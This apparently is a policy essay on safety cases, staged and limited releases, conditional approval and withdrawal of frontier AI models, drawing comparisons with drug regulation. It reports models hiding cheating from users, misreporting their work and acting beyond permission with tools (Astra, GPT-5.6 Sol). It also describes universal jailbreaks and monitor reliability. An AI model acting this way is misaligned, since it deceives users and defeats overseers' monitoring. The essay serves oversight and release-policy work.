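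Dividing the argument also makes it easy to overrate its strength, because a reviewer who looks at only one part doesn't see the probability that the whole argument holds. Suppose the reviewers are 95% confident in each of the four claims of the cyber case, and the case fails if any claim is false. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Depending on how errors in the claims are related, that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

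### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for applying safety cases before a model is considered for release. OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

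OpenAI had already done something similar the month before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. Results from the smaller runs served as the evidence for starting the large one.

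The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The team documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. A research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
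4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI immediately activates a plan to pause all the runs concerned.

The dissent report seems the most useful of these steps, because it makes it someone's job to disagree. The vetoes are weaker than they look, because all three people who hold them are senior employees. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He also worries about arguments that work through a list of known risks, and wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it.

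The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by employees or customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. But OpenAI has similar checks at those stages. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from internal use to customers, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

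OpenAI also acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases. If a developer pauses training until a review is complete, that review still delays the release, even though it happens earlier. A rolling submission saves time only if training continues while reviewers read. It makes sense to pause before the riskiest steps, such as a much larger run, and to continue training during routine reviews. The developer should include the time lost to these pauses when assessing the process, even though the release-delay formula leaves it out.

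OpenAI has since proposed common standards that would require a company to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses each capability threshold. Parts of a safety case could also be due at these thresholds. OpenAI favors basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable in post-training without triggering a new submission. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

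### When the EU wants its report

The EU's Code of Practice requires a single document at the end, the Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model, the assessment of its risks and the developer's reasons for going ahead. The developer must give it to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for the office's approval.

The full report may come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer has to provide an interim report without undue delay that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any material changes to the risks. Even then, the developer has to complete the assessment and find the risks acceptable before release.

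The Code doesn't require drafts during training. The AI Act does give the Commission an early signal, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A developer could voluntarily attach its training plan and threat analysis to that notice. A developer that built up its file throughout training would also have little use for the extra 15 days.

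The developer has to keep the report up to date after release. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. With releases a month or two apart, the last exception could apply quite often, although customers may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

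### Where the process can go wrong

Early results tend to be reassuring because an unfinished model is bad at most things, including dangerous ones. After reading two favorable parts, reviewers may have formed a good opinion of the developer and may dismiss a later worrying result as a fluke. One remedy is for reviewers to write down, before opening each part, the score they expect and the score that would change their minds. Another is to bring in someone who hasn't read the earlier parts. The EMA's ordinary procedure provides some of this protection by having two teams write their assessments independently.

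Some of this work will go into models that are never released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. According to OpenAI's head of safety systems, in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both problems are propensities rather than capabilities, so reviewers would have had little warning of them from favorable capability results on an earlier checkpoint.

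In the invented example, reviewers spend 15 working days on each model before training ends. If the developer shelves one model in four, reviewers waste five days for every model it releases. The waste may be smaller in practice because some evidence can carry over to other models. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, and a threat analysis or test of that base model might still be useful for them. Reviewers can also waste less time by leaving the most time-consuming expert work until the late capability results are in.

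A longer review gives secrets more time to leak. In December 2020, while the European Medicines Agency was assessing the Pfizer-BioNTech application, attackers stole documents about the vaccine from the agency's systems. Some later appeared online, partly in altered form. An AI developer's training plan would be valuable to any competitor, and reviewers would receive it months before launch. Reviewers usually need to know only how much more computing the developer will use than last time, which skills the training targets and what has changed in the method. They can read anything more sensitive on the developer's own machines.

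The most serious danger is that reviewers read each part sympathetically and nobody judges the whole. Suppose the capability testers assumed the model would have no browser, the safeguard testers tested only the chat product, and the release plan offers a browsing agent to everyone. Each group did its job properly, but nobody tested the product customers will use. The reviewer who is new to the file needs the full final two days to look for such gaps, and the authority to postpone the release.

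The question log usually shows whether the process works. The reviewers are probably just filing the documents if they have asked only for clarifications, if they have never reopened a claim after a change to the model, or if the final meeting covers only the part that arrived last.

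## Releasing to a limited group while outside testing continues

Some tests need the final model, and they can take longer than planned. Suppose the safeguard tests in the invented example need 20 working days instead of ten. The report then arrives on day 25, ten working days after the developer is otherwise ready to release the model. In a limited release, the developer gives the model to a chosen group on day 15, based on a report on the first ten days of tests, while the testers continue their work. Everyone else still waits until day 25.

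A developer can claim that testing caused no delay by counting the first day of a limited preview as the release date. Comparisons between developers should therefore use the date when each model became available to everyone.

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published the smallest version first, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had published their own model, the same size as the largest GPT-2, in August, so withholding the largest version after that probably did very little to prevent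 misuse.

### What to write down for each stage

A modern staged release usually has four stages. The developer should fill in a plan like this one before the first stage begins:

| | Internal use | Vetted partners | Limited customers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets in | Employees who need the model for their work | Organizations that meet published criteria and pass a security check | A capped number of verified customers | Anyone who accepts the terms |
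| Abilities switched on | Those the work requires, with restricted network access | Those the agreed uses require | Ordinary abilities, with strict filters | Ordinary abilities; verified users can apply for the riskiest |
| Outside tests that continue | Propensity tests and unfinished capability tests | Safeguard tests and unfinished capability tests | New attacks on the product as customers use it | Retests at fixed dates and after major changes |
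| What staff monitor | Agents that exceed their instructions | All serious alerts, and use outside the agreed purpose | Attempted misuse, shared accounts and wrongly blocked requests | Serious alerts and samples of ordinary traffic |
| What opens the next stage | No serious incident left unexplained, and capability results within the agreed limits | The outside testers' reports, with the agreed pass marks met | Safeguards that still work under heavier use | Does not apply |
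| What closes this stage | An agent that leaves its permitted systems | A stolen login, or a finding of severe danger | A way past the safeguards that staff can't fix by the agreed deadline | Severe misuse that staff can't stop |

Each entry in the plan needs a number or a name. "Safeguards that work" is too vague, because a developer near launch can always decide that its safeguards work. The plan could require three outside teams to spend 40 hours each attacking the safeguards, and open the next stage only if none of them finds an attack that works across many different requests. It should also name the person who makes the decision, and that person shouldn't be responsible for sales.

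A scheduled date alone should never be enough to give more people access to the model. If the tests run late, access should stay at its current level until the results arrive. Otherwise, a testing delay would make the release easier, because access could expand without the results.

Monitoring should cover the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found monitors much less reliable when they could see only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions than when they could read its reasoning. The model also often failed to tell users about strategies that it described in its reasoning as cheating, so a partner who sees only the finished work could easily miss the cheating.

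### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and had no plan to offer it to everyone. The company judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it selected eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They got access for defensive work, such as scanning their own code or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

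By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

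The partners were mainly using the model, not testing its safeguards. Their results are good evidence of its skill, which UK AISI also measured separately, but provide little evidence of how a malicious customer might get past the filters. Anthropic planned to develop those filters by first trying new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general access would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Within ten days, the company had released Claude Fable 5 and the US government had forced its suspension. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the model as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. It's unclear what ended the wait for a public version. The safeguards may have been nearly finished when Anthropic wrote the June post, or the company may have settled for less. Outsiders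 can't tell which, because Anthropic didn't specify in either of its Glasswing announcements a test result that would allow general access.

Anthropic has released the less restricted versions, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, only to vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programs. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of three access tiers. The preview began more than seven months ago and has become a permanent product for a restricted group.

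Mythos customers normally have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic makes a temporary exception for eligible security customers who already had an agreement that it would keep none of their data. A company that scans secret code has good reasons to want this exception, but it would make it harder for Anthropic's staff to reconstruct an incident in that company's account. A staged-release plan should list these exceptions because they limit what the developer can learn from the stage.

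### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a preview of its three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that the company had told the government who was taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI had collected feedback from nearly 200 partners during its own early-access stage in April, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

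CAISI ran additional tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions (Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*). The Commerce Department then cleared the models. OpenAI widened the preview worldwide on 7 July, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff*, and released the models to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

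OpenAI published a system card on the first day of the preview and a new version on the day of the public release. Comparing the two shows what the company added to its public evidence in between:

| | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Private teams attacking the safeguards | A general mention of outside testers | Four organizations with access from 3 June; OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch |
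| UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards | No separate account | Successful attacks in every round |
| UK AISI's tests for sabotage and ease of monitoring | No separate account | No confirmed sabotage of safety research unless a test started it off; attempted cheating in 12% of cyber samples |
| Share of a difficult set of cyber misuse cases that the monitors caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is a good example of how to word a verdict. Its verdict applies to a particular stage, so OpenAI had to make a new decision before the public release.

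The private teams had 36 days to test the models before the public release, 13 of them during the preview. Without the preview, OpenAI would have had to release the models after 23 days of testing or keep them from everyone for longer. The extra time was useful if the teams made some of their findings in those 13 days, but OpenAI doesn't say when they made them.

UK AISI's results are more worrying. In every round, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks (attacks that work across many different requests), often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking ability. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

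If OpenAI had promised to stay in preview until a round of testing found no universal jailbreak, GPT-5.6 would not have come out on 9 July. OpenAI argues that such jailbreaks probably exist for every model, so developers should aim to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. UK AISI's testers also had advantages that a real attacker lacks, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its filters. These are fair points against requiring zero jailbreaks. A rule could instead be based on how long skilled testers take to find a universal jailbreak without inside information. OpenAI's final card doesn't give that figure for UK AISI's attacks, although it would have been the most useful for deciding whether to end the preview.

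Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users whose requests are blocked can retry on a less capable model. The preview card mentions neither change, so the preview may have prompted them. But the monitors caught almost the same share of difficult cases in both cards, and OpenAI doesn't say which lessons came from partners and which came from attackers.

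The government's reasons for ending the preview are harder to assess. The framework under Executive Order 14409 did not yet exist, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* noted that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models. Outsiders don't know which result would have kept GPT-5.6 in preview for another month.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

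OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September. In its launch announcement, it promised paying ChatGPT users access "over the coming days". UK AISI had tested the model beforehand. A limited release that lasts a few days leaves little time for new testing to change anything.

More importantly, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group. It already had a program for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals verify their identity and get help with tasks that the ordinary product blocks, such as some malware analysis. By mid-November, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI seems to have also made a separate product for this group.

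Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. A restriction like this is hard to judge without knowing who chose the users, what outside testers are still testing, and which test result will end the restriction.

Restricting one dangerous ability is often better than restricting the whole model. Most customers don't need help chaining software exploits together, and they can use the rest of the product while testers examine that ability. This works only if the filters can block the dangerous ability without blocking the rest. If testers get past the filters within hours, as they did with GPT-5.6, releasing the model to everyone also gives the restricted ability to anyone as skilled as the testers.

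### What a limited stage can show

Partners are good at finding faults that turn up in ordinary work. OpenAI wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview whether legitimate users could still finish their jobs when filters paused or blocked an answer. A security engineer who analyzes malware will discover within a week which harmless requests the filters block, while testers who only attack the filters might never notice.

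Partners can also discover accidents. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in every 10,000 tasks, twenty companies can easily run the 30,000 tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

The limited release also gives the developer's staff practice at handling problems. They find out whether alerts reach the right person at night, how long it takes to block an account, and whether a fix for one jailbreak breaks something else. They can do this with a few dozen customers who have agreed to put up with interruptions.

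A limited release is much worse at revealing deliberate misuse, because the developer has tried to exclude the people who would attempt it. It also can't reveal effects that depend on a very large number of users, such as a flood of convincing fraud, or effects that take months to appear.

### What a million clean interactions prove

Suppose vetted partners have 1 million interactions with a model and nobody finds any serious misuse. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 per million. That sounds low, but a popular service might handle 1 billion interactions a day:

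3 / 1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 3,000 cases a day

The result doesn't mean that there will be 3,000 cases. It means that the trial can't rule them out.

A longer trial helps very little. If the partners have 200,000 interactions a day, they reach 1 million in five days. Lowering the bound to one case a day on the public service would take 3 billion interactions, or about 41 years.

The calculation also assumes that staff notice every case. If the monitors catch 80.6% of serious misuse, the same share as in OpenAI's difficult cyber set, the upper bound rises from 3 to about 3.7 per million, or 3,700 cases a day.

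Interactions from the same customer are not independent either. If misuse depends mainly on whether a company has a malicious employee or a stolen account, the sample size is 20 partners, not a million interactions. Finding no such problem at 20 partners is still consistent with up to 14% of similar companies having one.

The biggest problem is that later users won't resemble the partners. Suppose the public service handles a billion interactions a day, and 1 in 100,000 is an attempt at serious misuse. That makes 10,000 attempts a day, and if the safeguards stop 95% of them, 500 succeed. The vetted partners may make no attempts, in which case their million interactions would show no successful misuse whether the safeguards stop 95% of attempts or none.

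OpenAI partly makes up for the difference between partners and ordinary users by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, much as it did with its staff's coding records, and counting how often the answers break its rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 answers. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. These conversations come from a much broader group than 20 vetted companies, and OpenAI can use them before it releases the new model to anyone. But the people in them were using an older model, so the conversations don't include the more ambitious requests that attackers will make once they learn the new model is more capable.

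Evidence of how well safeguards withstand attackers has to come from people who try to break them. The developer should therefore report the partners' results separately from the safeguard tests, and never use a lack of problems during the preview to excuse poor results on those tests.

### Who gets in

A limited release gives some companies a powerful tool before their competitors get it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government helps choose these "trusted partners". In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy argues that this makes participation in the framework a competitive asset, which is one reason he expects it to become mandatory in practice. He also considers that developers could decline to participate and make the framework irrelevant, but thinks this unlikely given how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

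There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody can properly assess an organization's eligibility without them. It proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and publish criteria based on what an organization does. A water company could then qualify because it runs critical infrastructure, regardless of its connections in Washington.

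A developer that chooses participants alone could also show favouritism. At least four of Anthropic's eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) have invested in the company or agreed to. They were still reasonable choices, since billions of people depend on their software and the project was meant to secure it. But outsiders can't tell a reasonable choice from a favour unless they know the criteria beforehand. Anthropic later emphasised how many people an attack would affect, which is a good start. It would be better still to publish the criteria before choosing, give reasons for refusals and let someone independent check a sample of the decisions.

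HSF Kramer warns that businesses outside the United States may also suddenly lose access to the most advanced American models. It cites a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic models under a US directive. Anthropic's expansion to more than 15 countries shows that a limited group can be international if governments permit it.

Unequal access to cyber abilities can improve safety because a partner that maintains an operating system can repair a flaw before attackers get a tool that finds it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the defenders' advantage would be temporary. The argument for unequal access is weaker for abilities that mainly save customers money. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI also held back Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models. It rated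 both as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, which is a reason for caution, but most of their customers would have used them for everyday work.

OpenAI complained that government control of access keeps the best tools from developers, companies and cyber defenders, and rejected it as a "long-term default". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes it as a threat to American innovation and an opening for Chinese competitors. Thirteen days of limited access probably did little such harm, but open-ended previews for every release would do much more. Each stage should therefore have a date by which the developer must either present the results or explain publicly what is missing, though reaching that date should not force a release.

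### Stolen logins and early launches

Each new partner gives attackers another place to steal access. Suppose each organization has a 0.5% chance per month of an attacker taking over one of its accounts. The monthly chance of at least one takeover is then 22% with 50 organizations and 63% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its expansion. The real figures may be lower, because Anthropic checks its partners' security before giving them access, and OpenAI requires extra account protection from individuals who want its most capable cyber models.

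As long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, someone who steals a partner's login can use the model but can't copy the weights. The developer can block the account and read what the thief did with it. This protection is much weaker if the account has reduced filters or is exempt from data retention. Partners with these privileges should therefore have tighter usage limits, and a sudden jump in their activity should alert a person at the developer.

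Pressure to widen access tends to build as soon as a preview begins. Customers without access complain, competitors announce their own models, and the marketing department has already introduced the product. On the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said it planned to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks". Testers were still working, so the public began expecting a launch before the results were in. OpenAI could have announced which tests remained and what results it required before release.

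Expanding the group before a scheduled report arrives suggests that a developer is giving in to this pressure, as does making a stage too short to produce evidence. The GPT-5.6 preview expanded worldwide two days before the public release, which is enough time to check the servers but hardly enough to learn about misuse.

### When "experimental" postpones the safety report

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental". Within days, all users of the Gemini app could try it, but Google had not published a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to collect feedback, and that a model card would follow once the model was generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing, including adversarial testing.

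Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the first release and two months before general availability. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI.

Google's reply addresses whether it tested the model, and the missing report alone doesn't prove that it didn't. But a safety report is mainly meant to let others judge the tests, and for three weeks they couldn't. Whatever its label, the release was public and not limited in any way that reduces risk, because anyone with an account could use the model.

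The reporting duty should therefore depend on who can use the model. Once anyone outside the developer and its testers gets access, the developer should publish at least a short report on what it has tested, what it still has to test, and why it is acceptable for the current group to use the model. It can leave out details that would help attackers. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview even though only about 50 organizations could use it. Publishing doesn't seem to have delayed either company.

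### Why it fails for downloadable weights

A limited release depends on the developer being able to see how people use the model, change its safeguards and shut it off. A developer that lets people download the weights gives up all three abilities, because any partner with a copy can run the model in private, remove the filters and train away the refusals.

Choosing trustworthy recipients doesn't help much when a developer shares a model's weights, because one leak is enough to make them public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. A developer that gives people logins instead can block any that are stolen.

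OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing a series of models of increasing size. It couldn't take back a model once it was published, but the smaller models gave some evidence of what the next one might do. A developer can still do this with a family of open models. The evidence is less useful if the largest model has an ability that the smaller ones lack, which is the case that matters for safety.

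A developer can also offer an open model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Partners will then find ordinary faults and accidents. But their experience with the filters doesn't show how safe the downloaded version will be, because anyone who downloads the model can run it unfiltered. Before the developer publishes the weights, outside testers need to remove the model's refusals, train it further on dangerous tasks and measure what it can do.

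## Conditional approval and the power to withdraw a model

Under a conditional approval, the developer may offer the model to everyone immediately, but loses that permission if it later fails to meet stated duties. A limited release instead restricts who can use the model until the remaining tests are done. In the version of the invented example where safeguard tests take 20 working days, conditional approval would give everyone the model on day 15 instead of day 25, and completing the last ten days of tests would become a condition of the approval.

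If those tests go badly, the whole public already has the faulty product:

successful misuse = attempts per day × share that gets through × days until withdrawal

The public service in the previous section receives 10,000 attempts at serious misuse a day. Suppose the late tests show that its safeguards stop only 80% of them, not the 95% the developer had hoped for. The model would stay available for 17 days, because ten working days span 14 calendar days and the decision and shutdown take three more. In that time, attackers would succeed 10,000 × 0.20 × 17 = 34,000 times.

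Conditional approval suits a test if the public could tolerate, for a few weeks, the worst problem the test might plausibly find. A test of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen doesn't qualify, because even one novice succeeding could be unacceptable.

### Writing the condition

For the outstanding safeguard tests, the parties might agree on these terms:

1. Two outside teams finish their attacks on the cyber safeguards, using the same version that customers use.
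2. They report by day 25. Permission lapses on day 30 unless the person responsible renews it in writing.
3. Until then, the developer switches off the riskiest cyber functions for unverified users, keeps usage records and doesn't publish the weights.
4. The developer reports serious misuse to the testers within 24 hours, and announces any change to the filters before making it.
5. Permission ends if a team without inside information needs less than 20 hours to find a jailbreak that works across many cyber tasks, and the developer can't block it within three days.
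6. A named official can order withdrawal. In a voluntary arrangement this could be a board member with no responsibility for sales. The developer disables the dangerous functions within four hours of the order, or the whole model within 24 hours if that isn't enough, and moves customers to the previous model.

The interim limits in the third term reduce the harm most. If nine in ten attempts involve the functions that the developer switches off, the 34,000 successes fall to 3,400.

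The sixth term has two steps because an official whose only option is to shut down a popular product will hesitate to do it. Because approval lapses under the second term, the developer has to ask for more time, and nobody has to fight to withdraw the model. Drug regulators have tried both arrangements.

### Drugs approved before the proof was complete

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS could not wait for long trials. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out diligently, but the company can keep selling the drug until the FDA does so.

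Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined the cancer approvals of 2013 to 2023. For 46 of them, more than five years had passed:

| Outcome | Approvals |
| --- | --- |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still undecided, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 (15%) |

Only 20 of the 46 cases (43%) had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore relied on weaker evidence, often a delay in tumor growth, which is another surrogate. An AI developer could similarly meet its conditions by following one benchmark with another, even if the open question was whether the model helps real attackers.

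Many of the trials also run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A company that already sells the drug has little to gain from finishing the trial, which can only let it keep selling the drug or end its sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

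Regulators can take years to withdraw a product, even after it has clearly failed. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. By 2019, a trial with about 1,700 women had found no benefit. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020, the hearing took place in 2022, and the approval ended in April 2023, about four years after the trial result. Shortly before the approval ended, the manufacturer offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily but wanted several months so that women already taking it could finish their treatment, and the FDA refused.

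Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants the approval. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw an approval through a faster procedure. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company's plans make that date credible, and the first patients have enrolled.

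Starting the confirmatory trial early appears to make withdrawal much faster. Fashoyin-Aje and colleagues at the FDA (2022) reported in *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* that cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal lasted a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because companies may start early with the drugs they find easiest to study.

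The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received a conditional marketing authorisation from the EU after its rolling review. This type of licence lapses after a year unless the authorities renew it. The EU granted 30 such licences in the first ten years, from 2006 to 2016. Eleven became standard authorisations, after four years on average, and companies gave up two for commercial reasons. The authorities revoked none, and annual expiry doesn't help much if renewal becomes routine.

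The EU has since ended some authorisations, though not easily. The liver drug Ocaliva received conditional authorisation in 2016, but a later trial failed to confirm the benefit. The Commission revoked the authorisation in late summer 2024, but an EU court suspended that decision within days, and the revocation did not take effect until November.

In each of these cases the regulator had the legal power to act, but patients, doctors and the manufacturer had come to depend on the product. AI customers can become dependent within days, because they can switch to a new model by changing a line of code. They can switch back just as fast if the developer keeps the previous model running, so withdrawing a model should usually do less harm than withdrawing a drug with no substitute.

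For an AI model, "under way" could mean that before the public release, the outside testers have working access, staff and a report date, and have completed their first runs. The condition is already failing if the testers are still waiting for accounts on launch day, if the deadline has moved twice, or if the developer has lifted the interim limits before the report.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

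The best evidence on withdrawing a frontier model comes from June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, both were offline by midnight.

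#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

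Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology.

Both rules concern exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is one. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016, Commerce itself said that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also reverse engineer ordinary software,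 yet the rules don't count it as an export to give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them.

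#### Two accounts of the danger

Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable, Rozenshtein recounts. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company had refused.

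Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models (Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8) were also able to find these flaws. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but others can check it by giving the same code to the same models.

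An official quoted by Axios gave a different reason. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A better filter would satisfy Sacks's complaint but wouldn't harden those systems, so Anthropic couldn't know whether it would end the suspension.

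#### How access came back

On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

The technical fix was modest. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see what justified 18 days without the model.

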